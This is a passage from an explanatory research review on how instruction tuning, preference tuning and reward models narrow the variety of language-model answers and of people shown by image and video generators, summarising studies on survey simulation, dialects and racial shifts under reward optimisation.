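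This approach would raise an accurate portrayal from 20% to the same level as the composite, as long as both passed the threshold. It would not remove the composite, because a reward model that can't detect the error will rate both as good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction that divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, instead let developers specify how often each view should appear.

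### Asking for several answers

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for perhaps five answers and the probability of each, and software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. A narrowed model asked for one joke about coffee gives its most likely joke, but when asked for a set of five with probabilities, even its most likely set can contain five different jokes.

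Zhang and colleagues found that this increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. Human judges rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Ordinary prompt | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that also asking for probabilities made little difference. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o eventually gave 94% of the valid answers when asked for all of them and 92% when asked for probabilities too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 97% and 98%.

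The method works because tuned models can often describe a range of answers that they no longer produce when asked for one answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases the preferred option led by more than 14 units of log-probability, which is odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one, so changing the temperature can't fix the problem.

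Verbalized sampling can at best recover what the base model learned. If the base model had already merged the Hopi with the Acoma, a list of five portrayals of one group might show five varied people who all have the same features taken from the other.

### Narrowing on purpose

Developers often want preference tuning to narrow what a model says. If 80% of raters prefer a correct medical answer and 20% prefer a mistaken one, the model should not give the mistaken answer 20% of the time. Dierking and colleagues accept that this stage of training is meant to narrow the model's behaviour, making good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. They worry that the same pressure also suppresses legitimate alternatives and can turn a slight majority into a strong preference.

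The reward model receives the same 60 to 40 split whether the minority made a mistake, had no real preference or held a different but reasonable view. In the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. Slocum and colleagues therefore accept that giving majorities some extra weight can be useful because it filters out noise.

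Narrowing can help or harm a small people, depending on the request. When a user asks which nation makes a particular style of pottery, the answer should be correct every time, and strong tuning toward it would help keep neighbouring peoples distinct. But the same pressure toward a single answer would remove the variety a user needs when asking for a hundred Hopi characters.

Dierking and colleagues also defend a narrow default, as long as users can override it. For example, a model might suggest a recipe with meat until the user mentions being vegan. But when the researchers tuned models toward one side of questions about cultural values, the models became worse at taking the other side when told to.

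## At which training stage do groups lose their variety?

Most of the measured loss happens during instruction tuning, before preference tuning begins. The best evidence comes from one model family whose simulated survey answers lost half their spread at that stage, with larger losses for countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia than for rich Western ones. Preference tuning can still do serious damage, and in another family it removed more than a third of the variety that remained after instruction tuning. When two experiments used both methods to tune copies of a model on the same survey data, preference tuning preserved variety less well. These studies mostly compare whole countries, so they provide little direct evidence about small peoples.

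### One model followed through its training

Ziaei used the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people in many countries about their beliefs. Each of the 10,000 test items paired a roughly 60-word profile of a real respondent with one of six questions. The profile gave details such as age, sex, country and religion, and summarised how traditional, trusting and socially active the person was. The questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are ever justifiable. The model had to answer as that person would, using a single number.

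Ziaei gave these items to the base model Llama 3.1 70B and to saved versions from three successive stages of Tulu 3, which its developers built from that base by instruction tuning, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Psychologists call five of the twelve countries WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic): the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. The other seven were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

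| Version | Retention, all | Retention, WEIRD | Retention, others | Accuracy | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| After preference tuning | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% | 0.69 |
| Preference-tuned version, tuned again on the survey | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 57.9% | 0.55 |

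Instruction tuning halved dispersion retention and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Preference tuning then raised retention by 0.05, but the final stage reversed most of that gain.

The base model showed no gap between WEIRD countries and the rest. After instruction tuning, the gap was 0.38, and the 95% ranges for the two groups of countries did not overlap. The gap stayed at 0.37 or 0.38 through the next two stages. Ziaei also found gaps of at least 0.20 in finished models from several other developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but had no earlier versions of those models to check when the gap appeared. Qwen 3.5 9B had almost no gap, so instruction tuning doesn't always produce one.

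### How much of the lost spread was real?

The base model's retention of 1.22 is too high. Ziaei used greedy decoding, in which a model always gives its single most likely answer, so retention here measures how much that answer changes from profile to profile. As explained earlier, a perfect predictor working from these profiles would reach only about 0.31. Most of the base model's spread must therefore have been noise or an exaggerated response to details in the profiles. Instruction tuning removed some of this excess, and the average error per respondent fell from 1.12 to 0.93 scale points.

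The change made the model worse at representing a population, though. W₁ rose from 0.52 to 0.71, so the overall distribution of answers moved further from the real one. The base model was wrong about individuals nearly as often as the tuned versions, but its wrong answers were spread out enough to keep the overall distribution closer to the real one.

The profiles don't explain the gap between countries either. Based on Ziaei's country figures, a perfect predictor would have an average retention of about 0.34 for the WEIRD countries and 0.28 for the others, a much smaller gap than 0.81 versus 0.43.

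Some of the drop could come from the test itself. The base model can't follow a chat format, so Ziaei gave it a plain text to complete, while the tuned versions got a chat prompt. The first step in the table therefore changes both the training and the prompt. The test also had only six questions, and answers to two of them had helped determine the profiles. All prompts were in English. None of the four versions in the developers' own sequence matched the 52.6% accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer to each question.

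Ziaei suggests that the countries with larger losses are less well represented in the training data, but did not measure this. If scarce data alone explained the gap, the base model should have shown it too, although noise might have hidden it. The study is therefore strong evidence about when flattening appears in one model family, but only weak evidence about whether rarity causes it.

### Where the 11% figure for Nigeria comes from

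According to the paper's abstract, the most accurate model kept only 11% of the real spread for Nigeria. Ziaei had tuned that model, shown in the last row of the table, further on the survey, so the figure does not come from any of the developers' own versions.

For this extra tuning, Ziaei applied DPO to 100,000 comparisons based on 15 other survey questions. Each comparison paired a respondent's actual answer, marked as preferred, with a different answer that someone else gave to the same question, marked as rejected. Accuracy rose by 8 points and retention fell by 0.14. The formula in the previous section predicts this kind of narrowing. Ziaei set λ to 0.05, and at that value a 60 to 40 split among respondents would become near-unanimity if training reached its theoretical optimum.

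Retention was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the WEIRD countries. Elsewhere it ranged from 0.60 in China to 0.11 in Nigeria, with 0.55 in Brazil and 0.16 in Ethiopia. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya it was lower than a perfect predictor's would be, so the model missed differences that could be predicted from the profiles. Indonesia's retention was also low, at 0.28, but a perfect predictor's would be about the same.

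This is flattening at the level of a country, and it may conceal merging. The real spread of Nigerian answers includes any differences between the Igbo, Hausa, Yoruba and hundreds of smaller peoples, so a single answer for all Nigerians erases those differences along with the disagreements within each people. The example profile in Ziaei names no ethnic group, so a model would have had little basis for distinguishing them even if it had learned how these peoples differ.

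When asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the survey-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents. About four in five real respondents said the same, but the average answer on the ten-point scale was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o's answers also showed no variation. Developers have good reason to stop an assistant from defending domestic violence, but a health agency that relied on such a simulation would wrongly conclude that nobody in Kenya condones it.

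### Attempts to restore the spread

If the survey-tuned model gave its most likely answers only a slight edge, random sampling would bring back the others. To test this, Ziaei raised the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Only 3.7% of the answers changed, so the model must have been giving its most likely answer a probability of about 96% on average. Retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. As described earlier, the extra spread in a Qwen model tuned in the same way seemed to be only noise.

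Ziaei didn't try temperatures above 1. More importantly, the test covered only models trained with DPO on the survey, not the Tulu version straight after instruction tuning, where most of the loss occurred, so greedy decoding could still explain part of the fall from 1.22 to 0.59.

Reinforcement learning did no better. Ziaei had Qwen 3.5 9B produce eight answers to each prompt and learn from their relative scores. The first reward, for matching the respondent's own answer, changed almost nothing (accuracy went from 38.4 to 38.6% and retention from 0.73 to 0.70). The second scored each answer in proportion to its popularity among real respondents in the same country, and retention fell to 0.21. Among the River people, for example, 60% answer yes, so a yes earns the full score and a no earns two-thirds of it. The model therefore scores highest by always saying yes. Rewarding a realistic spread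 would require scoring a whole set of answers together.

Ziaei's other remedy, prior mixing, sends a small random share of the questions to a different model. When 5% of questions went to the original Qwen 3.5 9B and the rest to the survey-tuned Tulu, retention on 8,005 test items rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and W₁ improved slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Retention on those items rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria and from 0.29 to 0.53 for Indonesia. Ziaei concludes that the remaining loss reflects a deeper gap in what the models represent. The test can't establish this, because the second model, which the paper calls "unaligned", was an ordinary instruction-tuned model that hadn't been trained on the survey. Mixing in answers from a true base model might have given a different result.

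A small test on GPT-4o suggests that some variety remains available. Ziaei asked the model for the probability of each answer and then drew one at random, much like the verbalized sampling described earlier. This raised retention from 0.61 to 1.34. On the wife-beating question, retention rose from 0 to 1.02, almost exactly the human level, but on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, it overshot to 2.02. Overall accuracy also fell by 12 points. Asking the model to answer as one randomly drawn person from the population raised retention only to 0.68.

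### The stage of the loss depends on the data

Olmo 3 is an open model family whose developers released a version after each training stage, along with the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three lines of models trained from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct line learned to answer directly. Both went through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

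The researchers collected 16 outputs for each prompt across 15 kinds of task, from arithmetic to fiction, and compared the outputs' embeddings. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
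| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the data. Think's instruction tuning used examples from only two other models, whereas Instruct's used a wider range of sources. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because Instruct's developers started from the Think version that had already lost 62 points, not from the base model. Tuning it again on the broader data brought back 24 of those points. This strengthens the case for the data in one respect, since it shows that a round of instruction tuning can increase variety.

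The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss each one appears to cause. Think had only 38 points left when preference tuning began, so its loss of 4 points, about a tenth of what remained, doesn't show that preference tuning is harmless. Instruct had 62 points left and lost 23, or 37%, which is almost the same proportion it had lost during instruction tuning. The small recovery that Ziaei saw in Tulu after preference tuning needs the same caution, because instruction tuning had already halved the spread.

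When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, without written reasoning, accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers, but the answers remained about as similar as before. The loss of variety was in the models' learned probabilities, not in the format of the reply.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained. RL-Zero's high figure came with lower accuracy, as its versions solved 50 to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. In creative writing, judges preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories were less varied. By Vendi score, the 16 stories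 for a prompt fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6.

These figures describe the overall variety of outputs. Their main measure is based on mean cosine similarity, which Su and colleagues advise against using, but the Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 to 1.8 averaged over all tasks. Think's largest losses, of 78 and 79%, came on two sets of prompts that Karouzos and colleagues chose to represent differing values. This is worrying, but they acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared. A 78% loss of variety doesn't show that any particular people's view was lost, and one could disappear entirely with hardly any change in the total.

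### Differences between countries

The distance between groups shows whether they are merging. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for five countries in *PLURAL*. They used language models to turn people's answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 examples from 20 countries. Each example had a request for advice, a reply that fitted the respondent's values and a reply that didn't. They then used DPO to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

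The researchers tested the copies with 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give everyone the same bonus or reward the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with published scores for each country. Every copy matched its own country better than the original model did, with errors 16 to 28% smaller. In blind comparisons, people in India and Japan chose the tuned copy's reply as more typical of their country about 70% of the time. People in Brazil did so 58% of the time, which was not clearly above chance.

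But the five copies remained very similar to each other. On average, two real countries were 0.494 points apart and two copies were 0.089 points apart, or 18% as far. A copy can get closer to its own country without becoming distinctive, because the same shift in all five copies can bring each one nearer to its country.

All five copies started as the same model, so tuning created the differences between them. It is therefore misleading for Agarwal and colleagues to say that the copies "preserve" 18% of the variation and that current tuning can erase a country's distinctiveness. Supervised tuning on the preferred replies created more variation, reaching 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two, and more training might have separated the copies further. The comparison with real countries is also rough, because the published scores come from surveys of middle managers and the models'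 scores come from an automated judge reading advice.

PLURAL is therefore evidence that preference tuning is slow to teach a model how groups differ, not that it erases differences the model had already learned. To test whether tuning erases differences, researchers would have to compare one model's answers about all five countries before and after preference tuning.

The same experiment allows a comparison of two methods on the same data, as does Ziaei's study. Ziaei tuned one copy of Qwen 3.5 9B with supervised tuning and another with DPO, using respondents from the same pool. Both copies reached an accuracy of about 53%, but supervised tuning lowered retention by 0.05 and DPO lowered it by 0.11. DPO had the better W₁ (0.73 compared with 0.89), so its answers were closer to the real ones overall despite their narrower spread. The number of passes through the data differed, so the comparison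 isn't exact. Still, neither study gives evidence that supervised learning is the more harmful technique. If instruction tuning causes most of the loss of variety in practice, the more likely reasons are the examples developers use for it and the fact that it comes first.

### Supervised tuning that corrects variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised tuning has no built-in tendency to make a model too uniform. Their measure is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For survey answers this is 1 minus the probability of differentiation. They divide the model's C by the real group's:

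R = C(model) / C(real)

An R of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a higher R means the model's answers vary too little. The River people's 60 to 40 split gives a C of 0.52. A model that said yes 90% of the time would have a C of 0.82 and an R of about 1.6.

They also prove that the two collision probabilities can't be far apart if the model predicts the group's answers well:

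|C(model) − C(real)| ≤ √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the real answers. If it falls to 0.01, the two values of C can differ by at most 0.1. With limited data, the error can be in either direction. Random differences between training runs raise R, while a model that starts with its probability spread too thinly can end up with an R below 1.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small chat models, using two American surveys and the World Values Survey. They gave each model a demographic group and a question, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. Before the extra tuning, three of the models had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, with the highest values on the World Values Survey. The fourth was already close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models stayed within 10% of the right level on all three surveys.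 On programming tasks, two of the models began with more varied solutions than human programmers, and training on human solutions reduced that variety toward the human level.

Small datasets could make things worse. The model that had started near the right level on the surveys reached an R of 2.2 on one of them early in training, then recovered. The evaluation included only groups with at least 60 respondents to a question, a threshold few small peoples would reach in a national survey.

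These results appear to contradict Ziaei's, in which supervised tuning of Qwen 3.5 9B on 100,000 survey answers did not bring its retention closer to 1. The most likely explanation is Ziaei's use of greedy decoding, which can hide the variety in a model's probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities directly. Ziaei's temperature test would have revealed any hidden variety, but it covered only the copies tuned with DPO. Ziaei's test was also harder because its six questions were absent from the training data. Sampling from the supervised copy at a temperature of 1 would help show whether greedy decoding explains the difference.

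Like dispersion retention, R can equal 1 when the answers are wrong, and it does not detect merging. The paper calls its four starting models base models, but all of them had already had instruction tuning, so the paper doesn't show what happened during instruction tuning.

It does show that supervised tuning reproduces the variety of its examples, given enough of them. Survey data contain many people's answers to the same question, while ordinary instruction data usually contain one good answer to each request, often written by another language model. A model that learns instruction data faithfully will give less varied answers, which fits the pattern in Olmo 3.

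### Models that shift in different directions

Tuning pushes different models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote dilemmas in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference, and the model chooses which should prevail. For example, guests at a meal in India may be expected to wait for the host, but one of them would rather start while the food is hot. Tuning made Llama much more likely than its base version to allow the preference, and Qwen slightly more likely. It moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward the custom, Mistral more than DeepSeek.

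The researchers compared only base and finished versions, so the shifts could have come from any stage of tuning. They also measured which side a model's answers favour, not how varied those answers are. But the two are related, because answers that always favour custom don't represent people who depart from it. On average, the finished models favoured custom more strongly in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones. When 200 participants from five countries judged a sample of the dilemmas, they disagreed most about those set in their own country. A model that treats a country's customs as settled therefore leaves out disagreement that its residents would recognise.

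*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that tuning improved models' performance on three English dialects, but very unequally, and that most of the inequality arose at instruction tuning. The study followed models built on Llama 2 and Mistral through their training. In one test, the model read a conversation between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English playing a word game, and had to guess the secret word. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time for all three dialects. One version of instruction tuning added 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference tuning changed the scores far less, although it significantly improved the American score in one model. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17%.

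The models' answers to opinion questions also shifted. Ryan and colleagues compared answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The Llama 2 base model's answers agreed slightly more with Nigerians' than with Americans', by 2.5 points. The finished chat model's answers agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. They also moved toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. The developers never released the intermediate version of this model, so no one can say which stage caused the shift. The comparison measures whose views a model's answers resemble, and a model could shift toward American opinion and still be able to describe how Jordanians and Nigerians differ.

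A biased reward model did not necessarily pass its bias on to the language model tuned with it. The reward model for a system called Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 opinion poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the tuned language model kept roughly the same ranking as its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference tuning included hardly any questions of this kind, so the reward model could not affect the answers. Preference tuning could also include hardly any questions about a small people, in which case it would leave the model's picture of that people mostly unchanged, whether or not that picture was accurate.

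The clearest benefit was in languages other than English. Tuning intended for English improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested and never significantly reduced it. On a second test, which required models to find the answer to a question in a passage, the results depended on the tuning data. About 13% of the model Tülu 2's instruction examples were not in English, and it improved in six of the nine languages. Zephyr, whose instruction data were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six.

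Every finished model's Bengali score on that second test fell, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. Tülu 2's instruction data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers and plenty of written text, so a group can be well covered in a base model's training data and almost absent from the examples developers use next. For a people of a few thousand, there are probably no instruction examples, even if the base model learned something about them.

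## Do reward models push images and video toward majority groups?

Some reward models do, at least when software uses them to improve one picture at a time. In one experiment, optimising pictures against a popular reward model turned nearly nine in ten of the non-White people White. Tuning a video generator with versions of that reward model changed its share of White people by only a few percentage points, but the generator stopped showing Black and East Asian people, who had already been rare. No study seems to have tested whether such tuning makes two minority groups look alike.

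### How developers build and use image reward models

Developers train image reward models much as they train text ones, using people's comparisons of pictures made from the same prompt. PickScore learned from the choices of website visitors, who typed prompts and clicked the picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated each picture's quality, harmlessness and match to the prompt before ranking the set. HPS (Human Preference Score) also learned from rankings. PickScore and HPS both started as CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, so comparing them with CLIP can show what preference training changed.

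*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these scores to filter training data, pick the best of several finished pictures, compare generators, and tune a generator toward higher scores. Software can also leave the generator unchanged and adjust the random starting noise until the picture scores higher.

Filtering can remove a group's work before training begins. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected by the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images for beauty without using a prompt. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. None of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5, the cutoff for the strictest version of the dataset. But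 none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works did either, so part of the reason must be that the predictor gives paintings and photographs higher scores than objects. The effect also depends on the cutoff. The median score for the African, American and Oceanian works was 4.71, so at least half of them would have passed the 4.5 needed for the largest version.

### Optimising one picture at a time

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether reward models change who appears in a picture. They used prompts for 15 jobs, such as "a photo of a doctor", that mentioned neither race nor gender. Generators rarely produce varied people from such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman as the doctor. They then used a method called ReNO to adjust the noise over 100 steps to raise the reward model's score.

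On average across three generators, 89.2% of the non-White people depicted became White when HPS provided the score, and 76.1% did when ImageReward provided it. People who started out White nearly always stayed White.

When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, non-White people mostly remained non-White. This makes it less likely that any adjustment would bring back the default White doctor just because noise that produces a Black or Asian doctor is unusual for these generators. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest in sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in race and gender, even for unflattering prompts, such as one for a dishonest person.

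Preference training can't be the whole explanation, though. CLIP was not trained on preferences, and optimising for its score still turned 36.2% of non-White people White. The researchers gave each score its own weight (5 for HPS, 0.01 for CLIP), so the difference between 36% and 89% is not a clean measure of what raters added. The weights presumably compensate for different scales, but they may not have made the scores affect the pictures equally. The race labels also came from CLIP, which was used to compare each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race. A person might not always see a change of race where CLIP's label changed.

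Reward models also increased sexualised content, though here PickScore had the largest effect. In a separate set of full-body pictures, optimising for a higher PickScore raised the share a classifier flagged as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### From raters to a tuned video generator

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced bias from raters' choices to reward models and then to a video generator. They began with comparisons showing people doing everyday activities such as baking. In the data behind HPSv2.0, raters favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities with enough comparisons. In PickScore's data, raters favoured women in 11 of 18, but a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if they had no preference.

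White people appeared in 43% of the preferred pictures in the HPS data and 40% of those in PickScore's. Cai and colleagues call this a strong preference for White people, but raters could choose only from the pictures they were shown. If White people also appeared in 43% of the rejected HPS pictures, those raters showed no preference for them.

The researchers generated pictures of people from seven ethnic groups and had the reward models score them against prompts that left out gender or ethnicity. They then tuned a copy of one video generator with each reward model and had three vision-language models label the people in the resulting videos. The table shows their published bias scores for the videos, converted to percentages.

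| | Score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | White people's share of the score, compared with an even split | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (CLIP, untuned generator) | −0.07 | +1.8 points | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | −4.2 points | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −1.9 points | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | +0.7 points | 69% | 88% |

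(The figures for men come from prompts that named an ethnic group but no gender. Those for White people come from prompts that named neither.)

For gender, the HPSv2.0 results matched the researchers' expectations at each stage. Raters leaned toward men, the reward model did so more clearly, and the generator tuned with it showed even more men. The other two reward models had score gaps very close to CLIP's, but tuning with them greatly reduced the share of men. Small differences in reward can have large effects, as the formula for preference tuning predicts.

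The best evidence that the preference data cause the shift comes from another experiment, in which Cai and colleagues built two sets of 2.94 million comparisons from the same pictures of men and women. The man always won in the first set, and the woman always won in the second. Tuning with the reward model trained on the first set raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, while tuning with the one trained on the second lowered it to 65%.

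The pattern for ethnicity was different. All three reward models favoured White people less than CLIP did, although the difference was not statistically significant for PickScore. HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of the seven groups, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The test pictures may explain the conflict, because Cai and colleagues used a generator that could have changed people's clothes and surroundings along with their ethnicity, and image-text scorers tend to favour traditional dress.

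The published measure for the videos is also misleading. The share of White people fell by two points after tuning with HPSv2.0 and rose by four with HPSv2.1, yet their measured overrepresentation fell from 0.64 to 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the version. This happened because the measure compares their share with an even split among only the groups that appeared, and fewer groups appeared after tuning. Black and East Asian people had appeared in about a dozen of the untuned generator's 420 videos and appeared in none after tuning with either version. This is omission, although the generator had already left these groups out of nearly all its videos. None of the changes in overall ethnic diversity was statistically significant.

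### Attractive faces and the control scorers

Raters may also favour certain faces without thinking about ethnicity. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They believed that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when asked only about image quality. The bias was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings could have influenced those ratings.

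The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, and recorded how each edit changed the output of seven scorers. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, all trained on human preferences, the edit most strongly linked to a higher score was making the face more attractive (correlations of 0.49 to 0.68). Attractiveness ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

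Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly linked to the scores of either control, CLIP or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The predictor is a poor control for human taste because it was trained on people's ratings of beauty. Taylor and colleagues traced most of those ratings to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. CLIP is the better control, and since several of the reward models started from CLIP, their attractiveness bias probably came from preference training. Editing one attribute of an image can accidentally change others, but HPSv3 also gave higher scores to more attractive people in two sets of real photographs (a correlation of 0.35 in each).

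For race, however, part of the bias toward White faces was already in CLIP before preference training. Optimising images against CLIP made many of the people in them White, and Cai and colleagues found that CLIP favoured White people more than the preference-trained models derived from it did. Human preferences may still strengthen the bias in some reward models.

Mannering and colleagues also tuned two image generators, using HPSv2.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for a model that generates only faces. Predicted attractiveness rose in both, and its spread narrowed, partly because the attractiveness scores were approaching their maximum. In a comparison of 1,000 faces from the face generator before and after tuning, using the same random seeds, the faces became younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. The researchers didn't tune a generator with CLIP, so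 their control applies to the reward scores but not to this change in the generated faces.

### Omission without a test of merging

The prompts didn't specify race, so the changes in race are evidence of omission. If optimisation turns both a Black chef and an Asian chef White, people who ask for "a chef" will see fewer chefs from minority groups. But the generator might still draw Black and Asian chefs quite differently from each other when someone asks for them.

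None of the three studies tested whether pictures of two named groups became more alike. Cai and colleagues have suitable videos, since 294 of their prompts name one of seven ethnic groups, but they used these prompts to compare men with women. Labelling the same videos by ethnicity before and after tuning could show whether, for instance, people described as Southeast Asian had come to look East Asian. It would reveal little about small peoples, because "Southeast Asian" covers hundreds of them, and neither Cai and colleagues' categories nor those of Abdel Magid and colleagues include Indigenous Americans.

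The closest evidence is on whether scorers detect cultural errors. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, tested scorers on pairs of pictures about life in ten countries, where people had clearly rated one picture as the better match. CLIP's score was higher for the better picture in 52.6% of pairs, barely above chance, and PickScore's was higher in 68.0%. Tuning toward PickScore could therefore improve cultural accuracy on average, but reduce it for prompts where PickScore gives the wrong picture a higher score. However, some of the rejected pictures had simpler faults than cultural errors, such as a missing church, and the study doesn't report how often a picture contained another country's features.

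A scorer can also miss a gradual loss of accuracy. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that when generators edited a picture repeatedly, its CLIP score stayed flat or rose while people's ratings of its cultural quality fell.

### From one picture to a released generator

Unlike ReNO, tuning changes the generator itself, using many prompts at once. Developers can limit the change with a KL penalty or by stopping early. Both methods made faces more attractive. When Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", predicted attractiveness in one generator's pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

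For race, single pictures are a poor guide to the size of the effect. If tuning with HPS had turned 89% of the non-White people in the video generator's output White, about 99% of all the people in it would have been White. The observed figures were 87% and 93%. The comparison is rough because the generators differed and one made video.

A generator's existing default also limits what a reward model can change. In another ReNO test by Mannering and colleagues, all 300 faces were White both before and after optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues could measure a large shift only because they first searched for noise that produced non-White people. Ordinary users would seldom get those starting pictures.

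Two released video models provide a more realistic test, since each has an untuned counterpart. White people made up 97% of ModelScope's output and 98% of the output of InstructVideo, which developers tuned from ModelScope with HPSv2.0. They made up 89% of the output of both VideoCrafter-2 and its tuned version, T2V-Turbo. These shares are converted from scores that Cai and colleagues published.

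The effect of preference tuning is harder to judge in released image generators, because comparisons between finished models can't isolate it. Mannering and colleagues found that developers had used preference tuning on at least 10 of the 18 models on a leading open-weight ranking in August 2026. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports slightly more White people in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than from version 1.5, but the two models differ in much more than tuning. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared three generators and found the lightest and most uniform skin tones in Google's Imagen 4 Fast and the widest range in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Mannering and colleagues list the standard version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as one of only three models in the ranking without preference tuning. The skin-tone result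 fits the suspicion that tuning narrows the range of people shown, but the companies' training data could explain the difference just as well.

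## Can lost distinctions be brought back?

Some lost distinctions can be brought back. A remedy may add knowledge that a model lacks, restore variety that it has lost, or change only what it produces by default, and success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others. Retrieval adds knowledge, while better training can restore a model's ability to take a view it has stopped taking. There is still no direct evidence that any method gets a model to distinguish two small neighbouring peoples again.

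### Tuning on survey answers can backfire

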